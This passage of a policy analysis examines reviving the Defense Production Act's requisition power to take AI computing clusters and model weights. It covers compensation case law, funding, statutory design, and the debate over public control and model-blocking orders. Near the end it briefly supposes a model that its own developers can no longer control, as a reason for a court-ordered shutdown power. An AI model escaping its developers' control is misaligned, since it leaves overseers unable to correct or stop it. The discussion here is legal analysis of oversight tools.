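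Rent would be the largest item for a cluster. If each of the roughly 110,000 processors in the first block of Colossus 2 rented for an illustrative $3 an hour, six months' use would cost about $1.4 billion. SpaceXAI's contracts with its tenants would be good evidence of the actual rate. The company could not also claim lost revenue from renting out the same processors, because the government's rent would already replace it.

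A claim for lost customers would depend on how much computing the owner had left. A large cloud company could move its customers to another site and keep most of them, but a small one with a single cluster would be in the laundry's position. The owner would not need to be profitable, since Frankfurter accepted that even a business losing money could have customer relationships worth buying. That matters to AI companies, many of which spend more than they earn. But an owner without solid evidence of what a buyer would pay for those relationships would receive nothing for them.

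A developer whose unfinished model came out six months late would have a weaker claim. Its greatest loss might be its lead over rivals, but that lead is hard to value and hard to transfer. A court would most likely treat that loss like General Motors' lost profits.

The government would still have to pay if it took a cluster for only part of the day. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking, and that its length affected only the amount due. If officials used a cluster every night, the government would owe rent for the nights. The decision may not fully extend to computing, because the organizers walked onto the land and officials might log in from elsewhere. Under a revived Section 201, owners would be due payment either way, since the section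 promised compensation for the use of property. The doubt would matter more if the government tried to get the same hours through a Title I allocation.

### Who bears the losses if the managers stay

The cheapest way to run a seized cluster may be to leave its managers in place, but someone would still have to absorb any operating loss. The government faced this question after it took over most of the country's coal mines in 1943 to avert a strike. One small operator lost $36,128.96 during the five and a half months of government control. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, mostly for higher wages that followed a War Labor Board decision.

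The Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but no single line of reasoning had a majority. Justice Black and three others thought that because the government had chosen to run the business, it was entitled to the profits and had to bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more on its own. Justice Reed cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He feared the cost of taking over railroads and mines that always lost money, and would have made the government pay only for losses its own acts had caused. The Court did not have to choose between these views because the company had not appealed over the rest of its losses.

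The difference is large for an AI service that loses money. If a company was losing $100 million a month before the taking and lost $130 million a month under government direction, the government would bear all $130 million under Black's approach and $30 million under Reed's. A court today would probably start from Reed's view, since the award depended on his vote.

### Pricing a copy of a model

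Model weights are the hardest asset to value, assuming section 201 covers them. Companies rarely sell the weights of their best models, so there may be no market price. *Kimball Laundry* allows other evidence in that situation, including what the property is worth to its owner, as a sign of what others might pay.

The cost of training the model would be poor evidence of what the owner is owed. Under the pepper decision, an owner that spent $1 billion on a model nobody wants can't charge the government $1 billion. Compensation also is not based on the government's gain, so the model's military benefit would not set the price, even if the model proved decisive in a war.

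The owner's loss depends on what happens to the copy. If the Pentagon runs it on its own closed network and shares it with nobody, the company keeps its model and its other customers, and loses roughly the license fee the Pentagon would otherwise have paid. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, might be a starting point for estimating that fee, although it covered more than a set of files and included limits on use that the company valued.

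If officials gave the copy to a competitor or let it leak, the company could lose most of the model's commercial value. The fair sum might then approach the profits a buyer would have expected to earn from the model before a better one replaced it, discounted for time and risk. That period might be short. A freely available model of similar quality would also lower the figure, since a buyer would not pay much for a secret it could nearly match for free.

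The owner would have to prove all this. A company whose chips are requisitioned can count on their having some value, but *Kimball Laundry* requires the owner of an intangible asset to show that it has value before a court considers how much. *Horne* helps the owner a little, because Roberts quoted an 1882 decision that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying. Secret files are not patents, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that an owner is owed nothing because it kept the original.

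### An illustration: a $10 billion cluster

Suppose the President takes ownership of a cluster and values it at $10 billion. The owner objects and receives an advance, which was 50 percent of the President's figure under the 1941 law and 75 percent under Title II. After a three-year lawsuit, a court values the cluster at $12 billion and adds simple interest at 4 percent a year on the balance.

| | 1941 rule | Title II, 1950 |
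|---|---|---|
| First payment | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Balance after suing | $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Total before interest | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Interest on the balance | $840 million | $540 million |

The extra $2.5 billion at the start could decide whether the owner stays solvent during the lawsuit. If it had borrowed $8 billion against the chips and the lenders demanded repayment, it would be $500 million short under the 1950 rule and $3 billion short under the 1941 rule.

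The Court of Claims' *Kaiser v. United States* (1947) shows how the older rule worked on a much smaller scale. In June 1943 the government requisitioned 127,153 pounds of copper and copper alloy from hardware makers who had paid $37,587.29 for it, and valued it at $18,922.32. The owners rejected that figure, and the government paid them half of it in March 1944. In February 1947 the court set the value at $28,254.80 and awarded the owners the remaining $18,793.64.

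The court also added 4 percent interest from the day of the taking, as part of just compensation. That is a good reason to expect interest under Title II, even though section 201 did not mention it. The amount awarded for the metal is a less reliable guide, because the judges gave weight to the owners' ability to hold it until wartime restrictions ended. Three years later, in the pepper case, the Supreme Court rejected a general allowance for the ability to wait.

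The $10 billion in the example is realistic, even modest. Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 is about $38 million a megawatt. At that rate, $10 billion would cover roughly 264 megawatts and $12 billion roughly 317, or about a quarter to a third of the site. Construction cost is only a rough check on market value, because servers lose value once they are in use and a working site may be worth more than its parts. If the government took all of Colossus 2 and valued it at cost, the first payment would be almost $27 billion.

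The government might also need more cash at the start than the owner receives. Suppose $3 billion of the $10 billion is land and buildings. Under the 1951 amendment, the government would have to deposit that full amount with a court and pay $5.25 billion for the chips. It would need $8.25 billion, although the owner would initially get only $7.5 billion.

### Where the money would come from

Title II gave the President the power to take property but no money to pay for it. A separate clause of the 1950 Act authorized Congress to appropriate whatever sums the Act required, but Congress still had to vote the money separately. Without an appropriation, an official who signed a requisition order for a computing cluster would be committing the department to pay billions of dollars it did not have, which the Antideficiency Act generally forbids.

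The Defense Production Act Fund is one possible source of the money, but Congress set it up to pay for the loans and purchases in Title III. The Congressional Research Service puts the cap on the fund's unobligated balance, meaning money not yet committed, at $750 million a year, a tenth of the first payment in the example. H.R. 7688 would raise the cap to $2 billion, just over a quarter of that payment.

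The cap limits only how much the Fund can carry forward, so Congress can put in more. The $7.5 billion would take about a quarter of the roughly $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for fiscal 2027. But that money has other purposes, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $6.4 billion for strategic materials. Congress would have to add to the total or take the money from those programs.

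Title III purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall generally require an act of Congress. Section 201 had no dollar limit, so if Congress restored it unchanged, the President would need less approval to take a $10 billion cluster than to support a $60 million production line. In practice, the need for an appropriation would restrain him more than the text of the statute would.

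If no other money were legally available, the Treasury would pay the rest of the owner's court-ordered compensation from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no fixed total. The Fund did not exist while Title II was in force. According to the Treasury Department's *About the Judgment Fund*, most judgments before 1956 required a specific appropriation, so an owner who won in 1953 might have had to wait for Congress to vote the money. The Fund at first covered judgments of up to $100,000. Since 1977 it has paid judgments of any amount, as Figley (2016) explained in testimony to the House.

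So if the owner in the example won its case today, it would not need to persuade Congress to pay the $4.5 billion. The Court of Federal Claims now hears such cases, and under the U.S. Code's *Payment of judgments*, it certifies its final judgment to the Treasury. The Fund can also pay a settlement if it could have paid a judgment in the same case. The Fund could not make the first payment of $7.5 billion, because the President's award is neither a judgment nor a settlement of a lawsuit.

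This division gives officials a reason to set the first valuation low. If the President valued the same cluster at $4 billion, the department would pay $3 billion at once, and the Judgment Fund would pay the other $9 billion after the lawsuit. Taxpayers would owe the same $12 billion, plus more interest, but much less of it would come from the department's budget. The duty to pay just compensation doesn't remove this incentive, because an owner challenges a low valuation by suing, and the Fund pays any resulting judgment. Figley has written elsewhere about the Fund's "susceptibility to executive branch misuse".

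A dedicated appropriation would change this. The Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Judgment Fund cannot pay an award if another source of funds is legally available. If Congress set aside money for requisitions and let it cover court awards, the extra $4.5 billion would come out of that money first, so a low initial valuation would not save the department money in the end.

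## What Congress would have to decide, and the arguments over revival

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed reviving Title II by name. Some people want the government to own AI companies, which would go further than section 201 did, and others want it to have the power to block dangerous models without taking anything. To restore the old power, Congress would have to settle at least nine points in a new law.

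Most of the questions Congress would face are matters of policy, because the Constitution settles few of them. The government may take property only for a public use, must pay just compensation, and must give the owner a fair chance to be heard at some stage.

### The trigger and the property

Under the 1950 Act, the President only had to make the three findings before a requisition; nobody had to declare an emergency. The Constitution does not require a declaration either, but Congress could add that requirement.

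A possible model is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American economic sanctions. Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *PEAD 22 and PEAD 5* (2020), a scanned White House file of emergency laws, includes the text. The Act required the President to declare an emergency over a particular foreign threat, consult Congress first where possible, report at once on why the powers were necessary, and report again every six months. A new threat required a new declaration. A similar rule for requisition would stop an official from using an old sanctions emergency to justify taking AI chips.

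Congress would also want a way to stop a President it disagreed with. Both the 1950 Act and the 1977 law let it cut off powers by concurrent resolution, without the President's signature. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights that way, so copying the old clause would probably not work. Congress could instead make the power lapse after 30 days unless it votes to continue it.

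Congress would next have to decide which assets to cover. The old text fits chips well but model weights badly. The Constitution lets Congress cover almost any private property it is willing to pay for, though not people's labor. A modern law could list chips, servers, cooling and power equipment at sites above a set size, such as 100 megawatts, and state whether model weights are included. If the law doesn't mention weights, a government lawyer will eventually argue that it covers them.

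Congress would then have to decide whether the government may take the use of a cluster without taking title. The 1950 Act let the President choose between the two. The Constitution also permits both, though the compensation owed would differ. Congress could let the government take only the use of chips, since it rarely needs to own them. Congress could also let the owner insist on a full sale if the government keeps the chips for more than a year, by which time they may have lost much of their value.

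### Judges, hearings and penalties

Section 201 let an owner sue for more money but had no provision for courts to review the findings used to justify a taking. The Constitution guarantees the owner's claim for money. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. The Constitution gives owners much less basis to challenge whether a taking was necessary, a question the Court has usually left to Congress and the officials it chooses.

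The old wording, "whenever the President determines", would now make judicial review even harder to get. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review how a President uses discretion that a statute gives him. If Congress wanted courts to review these decisions, it could require a cabinet secretary to make the findings in writing and let a court set them aside for lack of evidence. A judge could then ask whether officials had approached other cloud companies before finding that there was no other source of computing.

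Title II gave owners no hearing before a requisition, though from 1951 landowners were part of a court case from the start. In a real emergency, the Constitution probably allows the hearing to come after the taking. The Supreme Court accepted a delayed hearing for wartime rent controls in *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), although losing a whole cluster is more severe than having rent capped. But if the government takes a cluster for six months and the hearing comes after three, half the harm is already done. Congress could require two days' notice where that is safe, require a hearing within a week of the taking, and let tenants attend.

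The 1950 Act had no penalty for refusing a requisition. A penalty copied from Title I would be too small, and even the $100,000 maximum in H.R. 7688 would do little to deter the owner of a $10 billion cluster. The 1977 law is a better model. It had civil penalties for any violation, criminal penalties for willful violations, and personal liability for company officers who knowingly took part. Congress could add a daily fine based on the cluster's rental price. The Constitution forbids excessive fines and requires a jury trial for serious crimes. The government could punish an engineer for wiping the disks, but the Thirteenth Amendment would almost certainly protect one who resigned.

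### Ending a taking

Title II set no limit on how long the government could keep what it took, and the Constitution sets none either, although the government owes more compensation the longer it takes the use of property. Congress could borrow the one-year limit that H.R. 7688 applies to some civilian controls. For a cluster, though, six months would be a more sensible first period, with new findings required before any renewal.

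The buy-back rules survived the 1951 amendment. The headings in the file at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library show separate clauses for disposing of real property and personal property. Congress can choose whether to offer a buy-back, since an owner who has received full value for its property has no constitutional right to get it back. A buy-back is also a poor remedy for an owner whose chips are obsolete. Congress could instead use a priority order to place that owner near the front of the queue for new chips. If the government had copied model weights, the equivalent of returning them would be deleting every copy and certifying under oath that it had done so.

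Last, Congress would have to choose an end date. It first set Title II to expire on June 30, 1952, then extended it by a year. The Constitution does not require a sunset clause, and frequent renewals risk gaps in authority. Neenan and Nicastro counted 53 reauthorizations of the Act by 2023, some of them passed after it had lapsed and then backdated. Backdating is fairly harmless for supply contracts but riskier for requisition, because an owner who lost chips during a gap could seek an injunction, arguing that the government had no authority to take them. A two-year term, with a clause letting existing takings run to their scheduled end, would avoid most of this risk.

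### Three forms a revival could take

The simplest bill would re-enact section 201 as it stood after July 1951. Courts would have some history to work from, and Congress could pass it quickly. But it would combine a 1951 power with today's much wider definition of national defense and leave most of the choices above to the President.

A standby law would contain the full rules but stay inactive until Congress activated it. The Atomic Energy Act's power over reactors already works this way. Because of *Chadha*, Congress should activate the law by joint resolution, which goes to the President like a bill. Congress can act very quickly when its members agree, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It is much slower when they disagree, and an attack that disabled military data centers might also make it hard for members to meet.

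The narrowest version would cover only computing capacity. It might let the Secretary of Commerce require any site above 100 megawatts to supply up to a quarter of its computing to the government for 180 days. The owner's staff would keep running the machines, and the government would pay the rate in the owner's recent contracts until a court set the final sum. This would be close to a Title I allocation, but the law would clearly cover owners who do not sell computing and clearly require the government to pay them.

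| | Old text re-enacted | Standby law | Computing capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a taking | The President | The President, after Congress activates the law | A named cabinet secretary |
| What the government can get | Equipment, supplies, land and buildings; weights doubtful | Whatever Congress lists beforehand | Computing time |
| Likely time to first use | Days or weeks, because the government needs its own operators | The same, plus the time Congress takes | Hours or days if the owner cooperates |
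| Biggest weakness | Broad, with little court review | Depends on a Congress that can meet and agree | No help with a shortage of anything else |

### Who wants public control, and who opposes it

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the most prominent supporter of public ownership, proposed in June 2026 that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies. The returns would go into a public fund that pays Americans directly, according to the business news site Quartz. Sanders argues that companies built AI from the books, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them.

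The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that a few very rich owners cannot be trusted with it. *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes a more limited plan from the strategist Charles Jennings, who wrote in 2023 that the country needed "to nationalize key parts of AI" under a commission modeled on the one that once controlled nuclear power.

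None of them is asking for Title II. Section 201 did not cover company shares, so the government could not have used it to carry out Sanders's plan. It let the government take particular property for defense, not run an industry permanently. Their arguments partly support a revival, since anyone who wants the government to own AI companies presumably accepts that it may borrow a computing cluster in a war. But they would probably find the old power far too weak.

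Law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be. This objection does not apply to Title II, which required payment. But Somin also thinks government control of a vital industry would be dangerous even if it were legal, and that objection does apply to Title II.

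In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues on economic grounds against both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He says that under either, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. His argument is strongest against permanent ownership and weaker against a paid six-month use of some servers, which leaves the company and its rivals in place.

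Other critics think the Defense Production Act is already too broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes it as a wartime law that presidents of both parties have turned into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* reports that in 2001 Senator Phil Gramm, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". By then the Act had lacked the power to take property for almost half a century.

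### Speed, clear authority and payment

Supporters of revival could argue that current law has a gap. If a war destroyed military data centers and every owner of a large cluster refused to rent one out, no existing statute would clearly let the government take the chips. A President might seize them anyway, as Truman did with the steel mills, and then lose in court in the middle of the war. A statute would let officials act within days, under rules that everyone involved knew beforehand.

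Opponents can answer that the power to requisition machines quickly is of little use without people who can run them. They could add that Congress has time to pass a law in most crises, and that most companies would cooperate in a real war. Supporters would reply that the power exists for companies that refuse to cooperate. They are right, and a company that expects a requisition also has more reason to agree to fair terms. But the situation they describe requires both a general shortage and every company to refuse, which is much less likely than either alone.

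Guaranteed payment is a reasonable argument for revival because it benefits owners. Without requisition power, officials might stretch a Title I allocation until it worked like a taking, and the owner would have to sue to establish that the government owed it anything. Under Title II, the duty to pay was certain from the start. An opponent would point out that the guarantee covers market value, not lost profits or a lost lead over rivals, and that the first payment depends on Congress providing the money. Congress could compensate owners for those losses by paying more than the Constitution requires, though that would be expensive. It could fix the funding problem by barring any requisition until the department has the money.

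### Leverage and investment

The most serious objection is that officials would use the power to extract concessions they had no right to demand. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, and the talks about Nvidia that the Pentagon denies, make this a realistic worry. A threat to take a company's main cluster would put much more pressure on it than a threat to reorder its contracts. The company would probably give in before a court could rule in its favor, which might take a year.

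The definition of national defense makes this worse because Congress has since added energy, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security to it, as the Hudson Institute recounts. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act* gives the counterargument that this flexibility lets a President respond to emergencies nobody foresaw. That is a reasonable defense of a law that reorders contracts, but a weaker one for a power to take property, because owners need to be able to tell in advance what might trigger it.

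A supporter of revival could argue that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic under a vague law, and that a precise law with court review would leave less room for bluffing. That is partly true. But the old text required officials to seek fair terms first, so nearly every requisition would follow a failed negotiation, and Congress could not simply ban requisition in contract disputes. A better safeguard is Truman's 1950 arrangement, which would require the Pentagon to convince a civilian department with no stake in the dispute. This would not help much if the President himself wanted to punish the company.

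Opponents also expect investors to build fewer clusters, or build them abroad, if the government can take them. Lenders would worry about being repaid out of a first installment of 75 percent of the compensation. Supporters can point out that American investment in plants and equipment rose from 1950 to 1952, while Title II was in force, but this is weak evidence because officials rarely if ever used the power and owners had little reason to fear it. The effect today would depend on the form of the law. A limited duty to rent out part of a site at market rates would probably add little to borrowing costs, while an open-ended power to take title could add a lot.

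The government could also avoid much of this argument by arranging for computing in advance. The Pentagon could pay cloud companies in peacetime to commit a share of their clusters, much as airlines commit aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The companies would have agreed to the terms, and their own staff would do the work. The government would have to pay every year even if no emergency came, and companies that declined to join would not be bound. Still, companies would be much less likely to refuse as a group, which is the situation requisition is meant for.

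### Blocking a training run without taking property

Requisition is a poor fit for officials who want to stop a dangerous model, because they do not want the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out an alternative on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside companies, and limits how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole field advances.

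Amodei's most relevant proposal is that the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that officials follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

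Unlike a requisition, a blocking order would bind the company wherever it computes. It would also cost the government little, since a ban on one use of property is usually not a taking that requires compensation, and the company could still run its existing models on the same chips. Owners may see that as a drawback, since the government would have to pay them for requisitioned property.

If a company ignored the order and kept training, as a supporter of requisition might warn, a court could send marshals to switch the machines off. The government would need to control the power supply for a few days, but it wouldn't need to own the cluster. Congress could write this shutdown power into the same law. It would be most useful in the case people worry about most, a model that its own developers can no longer control.

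Other bills, with different aims, would restrict AI companies without taking their property. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers of certain advanced models to give the National Security Agency access to them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That would help officials find a dangerous model but not stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would not affect a run on an existing cluster, and in a wartime shortage it would leave the military with fewer clusters to rent.

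Critics of Amodei's plan can fairly say that a power to block training could also be abused. An official could hold up one company's model to help a rival or to win a contract dispute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself warns against overly broad regulatory power, and Anthropic, as a leading developer, has an interest in how Congress writes the rules. Ackerman, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's proposals are far too weak. He objects to a draft bill the company backs. As he describes it, regulators would step in only if a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

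*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. By contrast, the President might be glad to sign a bill reviving requisition, since it would add to his powers, but a Democratic Congress would have little reason to give him a new way to take over companies.
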